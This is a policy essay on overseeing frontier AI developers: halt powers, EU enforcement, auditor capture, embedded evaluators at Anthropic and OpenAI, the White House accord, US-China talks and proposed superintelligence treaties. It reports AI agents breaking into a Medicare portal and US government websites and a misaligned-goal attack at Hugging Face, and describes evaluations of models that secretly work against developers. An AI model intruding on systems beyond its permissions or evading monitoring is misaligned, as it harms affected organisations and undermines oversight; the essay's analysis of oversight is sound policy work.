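A panel that reviews decisions after the fact should be able to fine a developer that hid test results and dismiss an official who ordered a halt for improper reasons. If it can punish only mistaken halts, officials will learn not to order any.

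### Objections to fast stop powers

False alarms would delay useful products and cost money. Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the danger. If a two-week halt costs $300 million and would prevent an attack that costs $30 billion, the halt is worth ordering whenever the warning has more than a 1% chance of being right. This calculation assumes that the halt would prevent all the damage, and it leaves out the fact that staff start to ignore alarms when false ones are frequent. The official should publish how many halts turned out to be necessary, and legislators should revise thresholds that cause too many mistakes.

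Abuse of emergency powers is a greater worry. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also fears that established companies would write the rules. Amodei's earlier proposal, in June, did limit officials. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), it would let the government block models only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research, with safeguards against political favouritism. Those limits would have helped when American officials had Anthropic restrict Fable 5 without publishing evidence. They would work only if a court could enforce them within days.

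Stopping may also let a less careful rival take the lead. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. A six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that, and a 90-day wait between a quarter and a half. The extra year or two he would like is longer than the whole lead, so his plan needs either China's cooperation or export controls that slow Chinese developers. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump has rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". This objection is strong against long pauses by one country but much weaker against a two-week halt, which uses up little of the lead and may prevent an attack on the country's own networks.

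Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they sell, and a pact to hold back better models could look like such an agreement even if its purpose were safety. A limit set by law would avoid most of this problem, because companies would be obeying the state rather than a private agreement. Until such a law exists, the government could give companies written approval to share test results and safety thresholds, provided they don't discuss prices or customers.

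## Checking developers from outside: regulators, auditors and embedded evaluators

An official can halt a dangerous model only after learning about it, and most of the evidence is inside the company that built it. A public regulator can demand that evidence by law. A private regulator can inspect developers under a government licence. An embedded evaluator, an outside specialist with continuing access to a developer's models and records, can work in the company's own offices. The same four questions apply to each:

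| | Public regulator | Licensed private regulator | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays it? | The government | The developer, from a list that the government licenses | The developer chooses it; the developer or donors pay |
| What may it see? | Whatever the law lets it demand | Whatever the licence terms require | Whatever the developer agrees to show |
| To whom does it report? | Ministers, courts and the public | The government that licenses it | The developer, and the public after redactions |
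| What can it impose? | Fines and limits on sales | Its own rules, and the loss of its approval | Nothing except bad publicity |

### European enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the developer. The Commission's AI Office does this work. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office has opened tools for complaints and whistleblowing, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

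The office began by sending formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, dates the first to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission can fine a developer for a false or incomplete answer, and can evaluate the model itself if the answers are inadequate.

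In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Journalists and campaigners had also complained about those disclosures, but only the Commission could use fines to enforce its requests.

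The European Commission's powers over unreleased models are less certain. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules would not apply during testing, only once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission gains authority over a test only after the developer has lost control of it, so it could not stop a dangerous test in time, though it could punish an attack and demand changes before the next one.

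The largest fine for poor safeguards is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a large developer, the percentage matters:

3% × 365 days ≈ 11 days of revenue

Suppose a new model would bring in a fifth of a developer's revenue. Each day of delay would then cost a fifth of a day's revenue, and the maximum fine would equal the revenue lost in about 55 days of delay. A developer that expected to spend 90 days on safeguards would earn more by releasing the model without them and paying the fine. If it expected only a 50% chance of being fined, it would earn more on average by skipping any safeguards that took longer than about 27 days.

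The law bases the fine on the previous financial year, which favours companies that grow quickly. If revenue has tripled since then, the maximum fine is less than four days of current revenue. These figures overstate the temptation a little, because a delayed launch also saves the cost of running the model. Even so, the power to restrict access seems to be the stronger deterrent. A developer that earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe would lose as much as the maximum fine after 55 days without access, and its losses would continue until it complied.

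### Regulatory markets

Governments have trouble hiring people who understand the most capable models. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a way to use private expertise without letting developers regulate themselves. The government sets an outcome, such as the number of serious incidents it will tolerate. It then licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome. Every developer must choose and pay one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators compete by finding cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcome.

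A private regulator could pay market salaries and change its tests within days, while legislators would only have to revise the target. But developers would have reason to prefer a lenient regulator, so the scheme works only if the government can tell which regulators are lenient. That is hard when the outcome is a rare disaster. Suppose the government tolerates a 1% yearly chance of a serious attack from each developer, and a regulator oversees five developers for three years. If the true chance is 5%, five times the limit, the regulator could still have a clean record:

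probability of no attack = 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%

The government would therefore also have to judge regulators by near misses and surprise tests, which would require much of the expertise it hoped not to need.

California's SB 813, a bill that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025, came close to this idea. The original version would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Certification was voluntary, so a developer that feared no lawsuits could ignore it. Victims might also have lost a good case because a certifier had made a mistake.

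The 2025 text of AB 1405, a California bill from the same month, required AI auditors to enrol with the state from January 2027 and gave the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register makes it easier to exclude dishonest auditors, but it doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Yearly audits suit financial accounts, which change slowly. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, AI could complete tasks eight times as long by the next audit. An annual audit can still check whether a developer keeps proper records and follows its own procedures, but the developer could train, test and release a dangerous model between two audits.

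### When the developer pays its checker

Capture occurs when an overseer serves those it is meant to oversee, and it can happen without bribery. A checker that depends on a developer's fees knows it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh, and a developer can shop around until it finds a checker it likes.

Credit rating agencies are the best-known example. Banks that sold mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Part of the reason was the fall in house prices, which an honest agency could also have failed to predict.

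An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives clearer evidence. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) studied factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment can't separate the effects of the payment and the repeat measurements, but a designer can adopt both.

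Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator has some of the weaknesses that the experiment removed. In September the company named the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. The evaluation fee alone is unlikely to sway a company as large as Accenture, but a critical report could also put the joint business at risk. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties.

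METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the nonprofit accepts no payment for this work, although developers give it access and free use of their models. METR relies on donors instead, and announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Donors' priorities may change, and METR can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

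A levy on developers' revenue would remove the dependence on both. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, a 0.1% levy would raise nearly $70 million a year. A public body could collect the money, assign evaluators to developers and rotate the evaluators every few years.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In the past, outside evaluators tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company monitors all its agents, and nobody can test those procedures from outside.

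In September Amodei promised that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed editorial independence too. But *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express based on unnamed sources, says that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

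On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level see less than METR but can also publish without approval. At the lowest level, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

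Three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories Anthropic had described in October. The two sets of terms may come from separate agreements. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

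That is a respectable reason, since publishing methods for faster AI research would make the race worse. METR was also free to share its main conclusions and to list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. But readers, including any legislator who wants to act on the report, have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. Anthropic could solve much of this problem by giving the full version to a regulator with a duty of secrecy.

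Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. METR's staff have similar access but lack the examiners' authority. Bank examiners work for the government, have a legal right to enter, and belong to an agency that can order a bank to change its conduct. METR's staff are there by invitation. In case 1, they could warn managers and prepare a report, but they could not delay the launch.

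### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups, each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning and plans a separate test of its monitoring systems.
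- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

This is much more access than before. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, who said the agents often missed key details or were wrong. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms the article criticises come from the announcements themselves.

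Those terms give evaluators much less access than an employee has. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complains in the same report that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

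Free access to staff matters because employees often know about a problem before any test reveals it. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) cites a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI employees had warned managers that new models were inadequately monitored during tests. The managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Evaluators who talk only to approved staff could easily miss a warning like that.

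Staff may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article published in Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees can't easily tell which conversations are safe, and a law protecting disclosures to approved evaluators would make that clear.

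The publication terms are better than critics sometimes suggest. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it can't request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an independent check.

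GovAI's September paper, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce have end dates, and the company decides whether to renew them. In case 2, OpenAI could therefore remove a critical evaluator by letting the agreement expire, without having to prove misconduct. The pilots score 0 on accountability, as Anthropic's trust does.

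Both companies lack an outsider who must act on a warning. Evaluators could report any serious disagreement with managers to the official who can order a stop, within a day and without the developer's permission. The official would then decide, so METR or Apollo would not have to both investigate and judge.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. According to Görgen, it encourages companies to put internal controls on training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said this committee is each company's own board.

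The signatories call the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that ignores them. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, mentioned "consequences" for breaking the accord but did not name any. On 4 October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to a new post overseeing the industry's commitments. Clayton has some influence, because a senior official can call a chief executive and expect an answer. But the accord gives him no power to make a company open its records, and the president can dismiss him at any time.

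In case 1, the board would still answer to shareholders under the accord, as it does in an ordinary company. It would probably be better informed, though, because it would hear about a dangerous model from an auditor as well as from managers.

Trump defends the accord as "a form of protection" and praises the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also says the Justice Department and the FBI will handle any regulatory issues. Hacking is already a crime, but prosecutors usually act after the damage is done, and it may be hard to prove that anyone intended what an agent did. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has opened an inquiry into the leading developers, so the government is not relying on the accord alone.

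A better defence is that the accord came quickly and has had some effect. The companies signed it 17 days after Amodei's essay, while a statute could have taken a year. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites it alongside the company's earlier promise, and OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But both companies had promised embedded evaluators before they signed, so little credit for them belongs to the accord. It may have done more to commit Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, whose plans for outside evaluation had attracted less attention.

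The accord could also be a step towards a law. The day before the signing, Amodei gave the Senate majority leader, John Thune, suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks. Congress could quickly turn the existing promises into legal duties, beginning with a rule that auditors send their reports to a public authority. But legislators may instead treat the accord as a reason to do nothing.

### Reporting incidents: the Medicare portal

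On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later, on 10 September. Görgen reports that the company wrote to a public mailbox, and that within days it published its own reporting protocol and a list of incidents that omitted this case. OpenAI later apologised.

OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August, so the delay had two parts:

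| Stage | Earliest discovery, 1 August | Latest discovery, 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion to its discovery | 44 days | 74 days |
| From the discovery to the report | 40 days | 10 days |

More than half the delay had therefore passed before OpenAI discovered the intrusion. A duty to report within a day of discovery would have shortened the delay by between 9 and 39 days, but Australia would still have waited at least 45 days. A 15-day deadline might have made no difference if OpenAI found the intrusion late in August.

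Faster detection would have helped more, and outsiders can contribute to it. Researchers at Transluce, for example, found that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission without OpenAI noticing. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that 80 incidents showed a loss of control. A developer could record every outside system its agents contact, and embedded evaluators could search that record daily for intrusions.

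Reports also have to reach the right people. European law requires developers to report incidents to the EU immediately, but this intrusion was in Australia. Under the White House accord, no public authority receives a report. A sensible rule would require the developer to warn the affected organisation directly, through a named contact who answers at any hour, and to tell its own regulator at the same time. Each country could publish such a contact now, but Australia can't make an American company use it without help from the US government.

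## Agreeing across borders: expert panels, standards bodies and treaties

With a hotline between governments, Australia could have learned of the Medicare intrusion sooner, but other cross-border problems need more than a hotline. Governments may disagree about how dangerous a model is, undercut each other's safety rules or lack access to the technology. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) groups functions that could address such problems into four possible institutions. Each could be a new organisation or part of an existing one, and most would leave AI development to companies rather than run a joint project.

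### Four institutions and their precedents

A commission on frontier AI would help governments agree on the facts. Experts would review the research on risks and benefits and publish their shared conclusions, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. Governments approve key IPCC documents line by line, which gives them a stake in the result, but any change must be consistent with the scientists' underlying report.

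A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI is much thinner, so governments would find it easier to push an AI panel's conclusions their way. Ho and colleagues doubt that a commission with broad political representation could reach consensus effectively, and think a less formal panel might keep up with developments better.

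An advanced AI governance organisation would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance. The International Civil Aviation Organization is one precedent. Countries can refuse flights from places that lack its certification, and they could likewise refuse AI products from countries that ignore the safety standards. Compliance checks could range from self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of data centres, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites. Countries find it harder to agree on more intrusive checks.

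Ho and colleagues doubt that such an organisation could write standards quickly enough or decide which models to cover, since a frontier model may be outdated and widely available within a year. A small group of countries could decide faster but might find it harder to recruit others later.

A frontier AI collaborative would buy or build advanced AI and make it available to countries that can't afford their own. Gavi does something similar for vaccines by negotiating bulk contracts with drug companies. The collaborative could admit only countries that accept safety rules, which would give governments a reason to join the governance organisation. But a country without reliable electricity or trained staff would gain little from access alone, and a model powerful enough to protect a country's networks could also help someone attack them.

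An AI safety project would bring leading researchers together, as CERN and the fusion experiment ITER do. It would need a lot of computing power and access to companies' models, which companies might refuse for fear of theft. Researchers could do some of the work on older models or without seeing the weights. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them, so Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments.

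### What the UN has set up

The panel the UN General Assembly created on 26 August 2025 closely resembles the proposed commission. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*. They elect co-chairs from both developed and developing countries, currently the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. A July 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) limited the panel to non-military AI.

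The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a full assessment in 2027. Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* quotes Bengio as saying that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The report found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. A shared assessment may be the only independent one available to those countries.

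The panel can also publish short briefs. Its first, published on 21 September, dealt with the Hugging Face attack. In Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), Bengio attributes the attack to a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The brief appeared 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which is quick for a UN body, but OpenAI had restarted its largest training run more than three weeks before the brief came out.

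Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up with pace* describes the UN AI panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. The panel synthesises existing research, so it depends heavily on what developers choose to publish. It also needs governments to trust it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, warns that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

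The panel reports to the General Assembly and to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN members that first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The dialogue lets countries without AI companies question countries that have them, but it can't make binding decisions.

The other two functions with an existing body are standards and safety research. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Its members have tested models together, including in different languages, to compare their methods. China was not among the founders, and the network can't make a developer submit a model or delay its release. The International Organization for Standardization publishes voluntary standards for AI, but in 2023 Ho and colleagues found little oversight of whether anyone followed them.

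### The US-China dialogue

The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to The Standard. An agreement between these two countries alone could therefore cover most frontier development.

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. After Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments announced that they would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

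US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

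Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human was involved, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. On 20 November Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

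A working incident channel also depends on rules inside each country. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which are serious enough to pass on. An AI agent breaking into computers in either country is one incident likely to trigger a report. Since the White House accord does not require companies to report such incidents, the American government could learn of a break-in from the Chinese victim.

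The United States and China will also need suitable staff. When they met in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models and act on the results.

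Even a simple channel between the two governments could be valuable. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital, the Chinese government might take it for a deliberate attack. A call within the hour, with technical evidence, could prevent retaliation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

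### A treaty to prohibit superintelligence

Some campaigners want governments to prohibit superintelligence because they think an accident with it could leave nobody able to respond, even with a hotline in place. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Miotti also helped write the MAGIC proposal, which paired a global moratorium with a single international laboratory.

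Campaigners for a ban on AI far more capable than people argue that developers don't yet know how to control such a system, and that once someone has built one, it may be too late to correct a mistake. They want a treaty because a ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. In October 2025, a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

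The institute doesn't want countries to wait for a treaty. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) calls on every country to halt the most dangerous work, especially AI that improves itself, and to bar companies that can't meet basic safety requirements from its market. Small countries could do this today, though a small market gives a company little reason to comply.

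Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a draft agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The main provisions are:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and smaller runs above a lower threshold are subject to monitoring.
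- Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.
- Members track the production and sale of AI chips.
- Members ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.
- Members may take protective action, including force as a last resort, against anyone who develops superintelligence anyway.

The cap is a thousandth of the training compute at which members of Intelsat for AGI would need permission. It is also well below common estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. People could still use existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

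The limit on clusters makes cheating slow. If each H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach the cap:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need only 29 days, so inspectors would have to find medium-sized clusters quickly. Tracking every chip from the factory would be more reliable than searching buildings.

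### Objections to prohibition

Verification is easier for chips than for algorithms. Only a few countries make the most advanced chips, and Ho and colleagues note that frontier training needs so much computing power that outsiders may be able to detect it. But a small team with ordinary computers can develop a better algorithm. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years, through both better algorithms and cheaper chips. At that rate, a run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years.

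Better algorithms would also let developers achieve more under the same cap, so a treaty without research limits would weaken every year. That is a good reason for MIRI's research ban, but the ban is also the hardest provision to enforce and the one that most restricts scientific freedom. Inspectors would have to rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. MIRI's researchers think their agreement would be enough if governments adopted it immediately, but concede that further advances could undermine it.

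A country might also sign and then cheat, because being the only one with superintelligence could bring it enormous power. Supporters reply that if nobody can control the system, the cheater would not gain that power and would be among the system's victims. This argument deters only governments that believe it, and a leader who puts the risk of losing control at 5% may still be tempted. The UN panel could therefore do more for a treaty by changing such estimates than by drafting any clause.

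A long ban would also delay new medicines, and Trump calls the technology "almost completely good". Supporters of a ban answer that existing models and narrow AI would still provide many benefits. The loss would depend on how many of the hoped-for cures need a more capable general system, which nobody knows.

The provision allowing the use of force is the most troubling. Members could bomb a data centre in a weak country that had never signed the treaty, which would be hard to reconcile with any idea of consent. Bombing one in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. Supporters argue that members would rarely have to carry out the threat, and that a race to superintelligence could itself lead to war. The threat might deter small states, but the two leading powers will comply only if both still want the agreement.

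Someone also has to decide when the conditions for ending the ban have been met. If every member had to agree that AI was safe, a single country could block the decision forever, perhaps to protect its own industries. Countries eager for growth could lift the ban too early if a simple majority were enough. A treaty could instead require a supermajority that includes both leading powers, and a public report from an independent scientific panel before any vote.

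For now, the American government opposes international regulation of AI. Trump rejects "any form of globalist regulation", although the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari has called for a ban on superintelligence. MIRI's researchers themselves acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments have tried before to stop an arms race in a new technology at the start. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, beginning with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working.

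Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

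The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse. Foreign inspectors would have seen a closed country's mines and factories, and could have helped the United States choose military targets. The authority would probably have had a Western majority, which would have controlled part of Soviet industry. Without the veto, that majority could have approved sanctions or even war. The United States would have kept its bombs and its knowledge while Soviet scientists had to stop their work. Stalin already had a secret bomb programme, which succeeded in August 1949, so he might have rejected fairer terms as well.

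Agreeing on the order of concessions would be just as difficult today. MIRI's draft applies the same cap to both countries from the start, which is fairer than Baruch's sequence. But the United States would still have five times China's share of the largest AI supercomputers, and China might refuse to freeze that gap. Either country could also veto penalties, because both are permanent members of the Security Council. A treaty could bypass the council by making some penalties automatic, such as ending chip deliveries when inspectors confirm a violation.

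The two cases also differ. Inspectors can account for advanced chips more easily than uranium ore, because few factories make them, and automated monitoring might check how they are used without revealing other secrets. But a thief can copy a trained model in minutes, and more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, whereas nuclear energy had no customers in 1946. AI also leaves less time. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American test, while Amodei puts the present lead at no more than a year in most cases.

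After the failure in 1946, the Soviet Union eventually accepted on-site inspections under a 1987 treaty with the United States that eliminated medium-range missiles. By then both countries had tens of thousands of warheads.

### How long each option takes and whom it includes

| Option | Time to take effect | Who is represented | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | 10 months from the founding resolution to a preliminary report | Experts from every region, serving as individuals | Nothing |
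| UN dialogue | 10 months from the resolution to the first meeting | All UN members | Nothing |
| Standards organisation | ICAO's founding treaty took more than two years from signature to entry into force | Member states, with expert advice | Compliance, if members close their markets to others |
| US-China channel | More than six months since the leaders agreed to talk, and still no published procedure | Two governments, for about a fifth of the world's people | Nothing |
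| Prohibition treaty | The Chemical Weapons Convention took four years from signature to entry into force, after long negotiations | States that ratify it | Bans, inspections and penalties |

The 10-month figure for the UN panel doesn't include the political work that came before. Leaders promised the panel in September 2024, 21 months before its first report. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, as Anthropic estimates, it grew nearly fortyfold in that time. A prohibition treaty that took four years would take more than twice as long as the panel's 21 months.

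None of the existing bodies could stop the release in case 1. The quickest way to change that would be for the United States and China to adopt matching laws and let their safety institutes compare test results. Each law could take effect as soon as the other did, without a treaty. This would leave out about four fifths of the world's people, though the two governments could let other countries challenge the laws' shared thresholds through the UN dialogue.

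The incident channel could include more countries sooner. If it covered only break-ins in the United States and China, the Medicare intrusion would not have triggered an alert. The two governments could promise to warn any country that names a contact, which would take little effort and require no new institution.

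## Giving the public a say

Every seat at the UN dialogue belongs to a government, whose priorities may differ from those of its people. In the written submissions before the first meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills and equipment) first. Most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Opinion polls don't make up for this difference. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) cites a survey in which 70% of people across 42 countries considered AI regulation necessary, but a legislator can't learn from that result which rules people want or what they would give up for them.

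### What each method can decide

| Method | Who takes part | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Anyone who hears about it and has time to reply | Nothing; the sponsor reads the replies |
| Opinion platform | A sample of the public, or anyone online | Which statements have support across groups; the sponsor decides how to use them |
| Citizens' assembly | Dozens or hundreds of people drawn by lot | Recommendations, unless a law gives them more power |
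| Binding vote | Every eligible voter who turns out | The rule itself |

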